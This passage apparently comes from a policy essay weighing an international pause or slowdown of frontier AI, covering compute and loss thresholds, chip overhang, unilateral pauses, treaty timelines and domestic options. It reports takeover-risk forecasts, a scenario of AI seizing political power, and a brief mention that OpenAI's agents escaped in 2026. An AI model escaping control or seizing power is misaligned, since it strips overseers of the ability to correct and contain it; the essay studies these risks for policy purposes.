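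The third row may become more realistic. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before the later stages of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed 13 of the models for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. They found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since then, roughly seven times as fast.

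Loss falls both when a developer uses more chips and when it finds better methods, but only better methods weaken a compute threshold, so the threshold isn't necessarily weakening seven times as fast now. The data also come from one company and a small sample of its own code. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports a concern that the curve's shape is partly an artefact of measurement, but doubts it.

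The jump may also have a fairly ordinary explanation. *gw's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once. This fits the data, since loss had barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. If gw is right, the average since 2022, roughly 0.045 a year, is a better guide than the recent rate. That average is about twice the old rate and less than a third of the recent one.

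Some progress doesn't show up in pretraining loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and developers reward good results. A compute limit therefore has to cover this stage too, as the MIRI draft does by setting a lower cap on further training of existing models.

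The response window would shrink faster if algorithms improved while computing power grew. If compute doubles every six months and algorithmic efficiency every eight, the combined effect is the same as compute doubling every 3.4 months. Gan did not model this rate, but it is close to the three-month case, in which the pause can hold only until month 10.9. The comparison is pessimistic, because a pause should slow research and a secret team might not have all the latest methods.

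### Lowering the limit or replacing it

Officials could lower the threshold as methods improve. To offset a gain of 2.8 times a year, they would have to cut it from 10²⁴ to about 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP after two years. A hundred H100 chips could reach the lower figure in about five weeks, and inspectors would have very little chance of finding a site that small from outside. Each further cut would make violations harder to detect. Restrictions on research, as in the MIRI draft, target the improvement in methods, but compliance with them is harder to check than compliance with limits on training.

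Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI has proposed limiting loss instead. Developers would agree not to go below a certain loss until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Better algorithms don't weaken this limit, because a developer that reaches the agreed loss with fewer chips still has to stop there.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea and adds Anthropic's own loss curve, but warns that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. For example, it doesn't account for reinforcement learning, so companies would have an incentive to put more effort into that stage, which has its own safety problems.

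A developer could also manipulate the measure. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z, and so would get an infinitely bad score on ordinary text. Auditors would notice that trick, but to catch subtler ones they would have to read a company's training code and data. American companies might allow this among themselves more readily than they would allow Chinese inspectors to do it.

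### What happens when the pause ends

Critics of a pause often raise the overhang objection, which is that chips would accumulate while training stops, so progress would jump when the pause ends and developers could use all of them at once. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) argues that halting AI and later resuming in a worse position would be a blunder, and prefers controlling the speed of development.

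In Gan's equations, after a two-year pause there are 16 times as many chips and research runs four times as fast, so the climb that would have taken 18 months takes about six and a half. After three years it takes less than four months, so a three-year pause delays the end of the climb by only about 22 months. If gw's account is right, OpenAI went through a small version of this jump in 2026, when it applied stored-up research and unused computing capacity within about six months.

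Chips are only one source of the jump. Larsen and colleagues point out that developers can also stockpile algorithms they have discovered but not used, or finished models they have not released. Stockpiled algorithms are especially risky during a pause because someone may steal them. Larsen and colleagues think almost every way of slowing AI creates some kind of overhang.

They still favour slowing down. An overhang makes a pause harmful overall only if the harm from faster progress afterwards outweighs the benefit of the extra time. In Gan's scenario that benefit is large. A one-year joint pause lowers the chance of catastrophe from 80% in a race to 27%, and a three-year pause lowers it to 2.3%.

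Those figures are a weak answer to the objection, though. In Gan's model, faster progress raises the danger per month but not per step up the scale. Speed does harm mainly by leaving researchers less time to learn. Critics also fear that governments and safety teams couldn't cope with several years of progress in a few months. The low figures also depend on the assumption that the first country to reach the top ends the danger from the other country's AI. Without that assumption, even a two-year joint pause leaves a 79% chance of catastrophe.

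Governments could reduce the jump by raising the limit in small steps instead of removing it at once. Larsen and colleagues note that in some cases the jump would never happen, because the limits would last or governments would relax them gradually. Either way, governments would have to keep enforcing the agreement when companies have the most to gain from breaking it.

Al Ramiah and colleagues propose capping chip production. If factories only replaced broken chips, no extra chips would build up for release when the pause ended, and the response window would stop shrinking during the pause. Stored algorithms would still be available at the end. Companies need more chips to serve more users, so a cap would restrict their growth in a way that a halt on training alone would not. Chip makers and their investors would also have much more reason to fight the agreement. A production cap is probably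 the most useful addition to a long pause, but it would make the agreement harder to sign.

Governments could also slow development without stopping it. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) suggest that from January 2027 companies use no more than 15% of their compute for research that makes AI more capable. In their example, a company currently uses 64% for this. The rest would go to serving customers and safety research, and auditors would check the figures. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that the limit would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They expect a year to be too short on its own. The limit would also leave an overhang, because a company could move the chips back to capability research whenever the rule ended.

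### What happens to a country that stops alone

Amodei's main objection to a pause is that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. If only the United States stopped, Scher and colleagues expect that China would catch up in about six months. Gan's figure is 12 months because China would lose its main source of ideas, but both figures are assumptions.

In Gan's scenario, stopping alone for up to a year works almost as well as stopping together, though an agreement can last longer. The chance of catastrophe falls to 29%, compared with 27% for a joint pause of the same length. But the 29% again depends on the leader restarting, finishing first and ending the danger from the follower. If the follower's programme continues to the end, the chance of catastrophe is 94%.

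A leader could slow down instead. To stay ahead indefinitely in the example, it has to keep at least 0.86% of its compute in research on more capable AI. That share is small, but a leader can meet it and still make catastrophe more likely. A rule that capped the monthly risk from the leader's own AI would lower that risk but raise the worldwide chance of catastrophe from 80% to 97%. The rule would slow the leader most near the top of the scale, so the follower could catch up just when both countries' systems were most dangerous.

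Lifland and colleagues reply that a slower American industry would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to learn from and worse methods to steal. Gan's model supports this. Halving the rate at which the follower picks up ideas lengthens its catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months, while halving the growth of its research capacity lengthens it only to 13.3 months. Better security at American companies may therefore protect the lead more than tighter chip controls would, though it may be harder to achieve.

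*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that the American lead in chips matters more than a few months' lead in research. The United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. A leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, which might let it do research 1.9 times as fast at equal ability. The American company could therefore use part of its lead for safety and still keep up. Parrack defends slowing research while AI use continues, not a halt, and the argument depends on export controls that keep China short of chips.

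In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that the United States should pause before China does. Lifland thinks making AI safe will take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. In Lifland's view, an immediate American pause would gain time and show China that the United States was serious. If talks failed, Lifland would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing to China.

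In Gan's example, this plan would have about five months to work. China would keep advancing while the United States waited, and by then it would be less than 6.89 months from catching up. Under the baseline assumptions, a joint pause could then no longer start unless the United States had resumed development in the meantime. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the five months to about eight and a half, still far less than the four years Guest expects talks to take.

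## Could the whole sequence be finished in time?

Whether the sequence could be finished in time depends at least as much on how fast AI advances as on diplomacy. If the United States and China opened serious talks on a compute pause in December 2026, inspectors would probably be fully at work around the end of 2031. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher almost four years before that. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks full automation is more likely to come around 2040, which would leave plenty of time.

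### Adding up the stages

These dates assume that officials and the public in both countries are already alarmed, and that both governments want an agreement enough to reach one. Neither government has asked for a halt. For each year until they are ready, every date in the table moves a year later.

| Case | Talks | Signature | Delay before the terms apply | Set-up | Full oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
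| Fast | 2 years | December 2028 | None | 1–3 months | January to March 2029 |
| Central | 4 years | December 2030 | 6 months | 6–12 months | December 2031 to June 2032 |
| Slow | 8 years | December 2034 | 4 years 3 months | 1 year | March 2040 |

The lengths of the talks are Oliver Guest's best estimate and the two ends of his range. The set-up times come from the Bristol report. In the fast case, governments apply the terms on the day they sign. In the slow case, they wait as long as they did for the Chemical Weapons Convention.

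In the central case, companies would have to stop large training runs in June 2031, but full checks would take another 6 to 12 months. That wait would use up much of a short pause. In Gan's example, a pause stops being worth its monitoring costs after 18.9 months, so about a third to almost two thirds of that time would pass before the checks were complete.

The fast and slow cases are both unlikely, because each needs every stage to go the same way, so they shouldn't be read as the ends of a probability range. Guest's range leaves about a 5% chance that talks take less than two years. Suppose there is also a 25% chance that governments apply the terms at once, and the same chance that set-up takes no more than three months. If the three are unrelated, the chance of all of them happening is 0.05 × 0.25 × 0.25, or about 0.3%. If the same fear drives all three, the chance is higher, but it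 can't exceed 5%. Speed in one stage could also slow another, since negotiators who rush a text may leave disputes that delay the inspectors later.

Adding the central estimates for everything after signature to Guest's two to eight years for the talks gives a more useful range, in which full oversight would begin between the end of 2029 and the middle of 2036. This is still somewhat too narrow for a 90% range, because it treats the length of the later stages as nearly certain. It also covers only talks that succeed.

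Governments could save time by running stages at the same time. If they trained inspectors and registered chips during the talks, set-up might take 1 to 3 months instead of 6 to 12. If they also applied the terms from signature, the central case would end about a year sooner, in early 2031. The slow case would end five years sooner, in early 2035, because most of its delay after signature is the wait for ratification.

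But overlapping the steps after signature would not shorten the talks, which take up at least 70% of the central case. Only earlier work on definitions and checks, or a narrower agreement, would do that. Governments could also pause first and negotiate afterwards, as the nuclear powers did with testing in 1958, and accept that nobody would inspect the pause for a while. An agreement that relied on monitors inside chips would be delayed by the hardware instead, because not enough chips could have monitors before mid-2032 even if chip makers started now.

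### How soon might AI get there?

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives March 2028 as the company's target for an automated AI researcher that works under human supervision. Some scepticism is reasonable, since this is a company's target for its own product. But by its own measurements, OpenAI met its previous target, which was to have an automated "research intern" by September 2026 that could carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The intern still needs help. Over six months, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

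In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a more capable system, a "superhuman AI researcher", would probably arrive even sooner, in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. A company with such a system would rather dismiss all its human researchers than have the world's best human team without AI. Lifland and colleagues also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

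Their main evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. From this they calculated that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of this happening by November below 4%. They then extended several trends, such as the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI carries out, and most of them reached the milestone between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

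This relies heavily on one estimate about one company, and METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3. The forecasts also change quickly. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an easier milestone, the automation of software engineering, from late 2029 to mid-2028 in one quarter. A diplomat could reasonably hesitate to plan a treaty around a date that shifts by more than a year between two rounds of talks. Still, both revisions moved the dates earlier.

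The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes a similar change of mind in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). Earlier in the year Patel thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, but now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, possibly as early as 2027. Patel argues from mathematics, where AI has solved famous problems through great persistence and by connecting ideas from different areas. Patel thinks this ability is worth even more in AI research, because mathematicians want to understand why something is true, while an AI company mostly needs to know whether a new method works.

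Erdil disagrees mainly about what happens once AI does the research. The forecasts of very rapid change assume that AI could keep finding better methods with the same chips and data, each improvement speeding up the next. Erdil thinks the evidence for such a long chain is weak, and gives it a 10–20% chance of happening over the next three years. Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026) gives 2040 as Erdil's median date for full automation. Kokotajlo, the other guest, put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 above 50%.

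Other views are more extreme in both directions. According to Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, sees a one in three chance that AI powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) agrees that models will soon be superhuman at the engineering behind AI research, but expects this to make experiments easier without making the models dramatically different.

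| Forecast | Milestone | Date | Fast case (early 2029) | Central case (turn of 2031 to 2032) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 | Over a year late | At least four years late |
| OpenAI | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 (target) | About a year late | Almost four years late |
| Patel | AI equal to the best experts in every field | By 2030 | About a year early | About two years late |
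| Erdil | Full automation | 2040 (median) | Eleven years early | Eight years early |

A treaty that arrived after one of these milestones could still be useful. Governments can switch off an automated researcher that people supervise, and stopping at that level would be safer than continuing. But the treaty would have to be much stricter, because a violator would start with better models and could need less time and fewer people to finish.

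### The Bristol report's 40%

Guest did not estimate the chance of reaching an agreement before a catastrophe. The Bristol report attempted an estimate in 2023 and put the chance of having enough time at 40% or more.

The author began with three developments that would make an agreement useless. First, AI might become so efficient that the supply of chips no longer limited it. The author gave this a 20–40% chance. Second, an AI system might seize political power, which the author thought more than 80% likely within a year of "transformative AI", meaning software that could raise world economic growth from 2–3% a year to over 20%. Third, economies might come to depend on AI so heavily that restricting it became too costly. The author gave this a 60–80% chance and expected it about two years before transformative AI, so in practice this was the deadline.

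The dates for transformative AI came from a review of published forecasts, with a 10% chance of arrival by 2025 and a 50% chance by 2045. The median deadline was therefore about 2043, and an agreement working by 2032 would have been in place more than a decade earlier.

The 40% is a judgement, not a calculation from these inputs, which seem to support a higher number. If the chance of transformative AI rose steadily from 10% in 2025 to 50% in 2045, it would be 28% by 2034. An agreement in place by 2032 would then have a 72% chance of coming at least two years before transformative AI. The author may have wanted a margin for delays, and gave the figure as "at least" 40%. The 40% also covers only whether there is enough time. If Guest's 40% chance of serious talks is independent of it, the chance of both is about 16%.

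The AI forecasts are the most clearly out of date. Replacing 2045 with Patel's 2030 would move the deadline to 2028, before even the fast case is complete. Using Erdil's 2040 would move it to 2038, about six years after the central case is complete. These substitutions are rough because neither Patel's nor Erdil's milestone is defined by economic growth. The 40% now looks too high for someone who shares Patel's view and too low for someone who shares Erdil's, since a median of 2040 implies better than even odds that full automation comes after 2034.

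The author also thought officials would more likely than not be alarmed by 2026, but those in Washington probably aren't yet. The economy may also come to depend heavily on AI earlier than expected, given how much of the stock market already depends on AI companies. The author had not yet considered a new analysis of how quickly AI might speed up its own development, which is now the main reason forecasters give for short timelines.

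### Slowing down without a treaty

Governments don't need a treaty to restrict their own companies. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland and colleagues describe four ways the American government could slow companies down. They think it could start with little set-up time, although the last option, a limit on risk, would need more preparation, and some options might need approval from Congress.

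| Option | Rule | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Companies use all their compute to serve outside customers | They could stockpile training data and keep making models cheaper to run |
| Compute shares | At least 70% of compute for customers and 25% for published safety research | Some safety research also makes models more capable |
| Older models for research | Only models that finished training at least nine months ago may help with AI research | Auditors must decide what counts as AI research |
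| Risk limit | Outside assessors estimate each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe, which must stay below a cap | The result depends on judgement, and companies would press the assessors |

The proposed sequence would start with the pause as a stopgap, followed by either the compute shares or the nine-month rule, and then the risk limit once competent assessors existed. Auditors with the same access as employees would enforce the rules.

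An auditor often can't tell safety research from research that makes models more capable, so companies would have to publish the results and most of the code from work done with the compute set aside for safety research. A company that used this compute to improve its models would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors. Lifland and colleagues suggest setting aside 5% at first, low enough that little harm would follow if companies misused all of it.

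Lifland and colleagues imagine a full-speed race with a 75% chance that AI takes over irreversibly, and a risk limit that reduces this to about 40%. With three leading companies, the limit allows each of them roughly a 1% chance per month of causing such a takeover. By comparison, American aviation rules allow a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. Lifland and colleagues accept such a high limit because they assume that the United States also has to stay ahead of China.

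A domestic slowdown would gain about a year if China did not follow, much less than the five years in the central case. If it began in 2028, though, it could get the United States past early 2029, the date in the fast case. In Gan's example, both the nine-month rule and the risk limit raise worldwide risk if China keeps racing, while minimum compute shares spread the delay more evenly.

A limit that covers only the newest model would probably lead developers to move chips to the next most advanced one. In the summer of 2026, after its agents escaped, OpenAI stopped one stage of training on its latest models for two weeks. In August it restricted work on its Astra model to more secure systems, and within a week the chips assigned to models of that class fell by 59%. More work on other models made up about 85% of the drop, so the total in the workloads OpenAI examined barely changed. This shift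 is an argument for limits on all frontier training or on the compute that research may use.

Companies could also act voluntarily. Christiano wants AI companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. Otherwise, China could steal a dangerous system and leave them unable to slow down. Lifland and colleagues now recommend an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement.

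### Plan A

*AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, describes a slowdown called Plan A. The group recommends the plan but does not predict that governments will follow it. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, which would otherwise have arrived in 2030. They pause frontier development in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and restart it in 2040.

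The agreement starts with a shorter halt. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, each country declares its computing infrastructure and the whole world temporarily stops training new models, which would probably be verified by checking that chips are only running existing ones. After long negotiations, development continues more slowly until the five-year pause. Change would still feel fast during the slowdown, since only 8% of Americans would still be in paid work by the mid-2030s.

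Plan A includes what Lifland and colleagues call "mutually assured compute destruction" to deal with the overhang of chips if the agreement collapsed. A permanent halt would have the same problem for longer. According to the unofficial summary, such a halt would almost certainly fall apart within years or decades, and the longer it lasted, the more likely a secret project would be to succeed. Some readers of the plan reply that governments could destroy much of the existing chip stock as part of the deal.

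Signing by the end of 2029 would require talks of about three years, and by Guest's figures, serious talks have roughly a one in four chance of finishing that quickly. The larger problem is that the group's own forecasts have changed. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, an agreement in 2029 would be too late to prevent the rapid self-improvement it was meant to stop. This explains why several of the same people were calling for an industry pause by November.

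A reader commenting on the announcement objects that the plan assumes American leaders will, by 2028, see AI as a race to superintelligence that they must settle with China, a view few politicians hold today. The commenter adds that a government that did believe this would be more likely to take over the AI companies than to leave them in private hands while it negotiated with Beijing. The United States has legal precedents for such a takeover, and voters might prefer a simple, drastic promise to a complicated treaty.

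### Do partial steps lead to a halt or replace it?

Lifland and colleagues expect early restrictions to make later ones easier. They disagree about whether the United States should slow down aggressively now, but all want it to try a moderate slowdown now so that officials and auditors learn how to carry one out. An American rule would also set a precedent, and China might adopt something similar because it also wants AI to be safe. The two countries could then be following a joint policy before they formally agreed to one. Scher and colleagues likewise describe a version of their agreement that builds up in stages.

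Preparation also makes a halt less disruptive. Lifland and colleagues think that without it, a sudden international pause might force countries to shut down most of their AI chips for a time, because nobody could confirm what the chips were doing. A leader who is frightened enough to stop training may still refuse to switch off services that businesses depend on. If engineers had already fitted equipment to monitor the chips, people could keep using existing models.

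The opposite view is that politicians do only enough to say they have acted. The White House accord followed this pattern in September, when a request for an international effort produced voluntary audits. The Limited Test Ban Treaty is a more serious warning, because it ended most of the fallout that had frightened people, and governments took another 33 years to agree on a text banning underground tests. A mild rule on AI could similarly prevent the visible accidents that would have created support for a halt, while the most capable models kept improving inside the companies. Lifland and colleagues themselves warn that a badly run system of risk assessments could crowd out rules that are harder to manipulate.

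Acting early may also use up support before it is strong enough. Erdil thinks it is too soon to pause, and one argument in Patel's debate was that people still would not understand the stakes. If a pause in 2027 ended with nothing visibly wrong, voters might conclude that the danger had been exaggerated. But Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that the United States should stop antagonising China if it may later need a treaty. That would require less sacrifice than a pause and could shorten the talks.

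The lasting results of a partial step probably matter more than its strictness. A register of chips or a team of experienced auditors would be just as useful under a treaty, and a law that lets the government stop one training run could be extended to all of them. Voluntary promises leave much less behind, and a company can drop them. Negotiators can also write the next step into the first agreement. The Montreal Protocol, for example, lets its members tighten its limits by vote.

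The risk of accepting a weak measure depends on how much time is left. If Lifland and colleagues' forecast of 2027 is right, no treaty could be ready first, so governments would lose almost nothing by adopting a domestic rule instead. If Erdil's forecast of 2040 is right, governments have time to hold out for an agreement with proper inspections, and a weak agreement that satisfied everybody could waste most of a decade.
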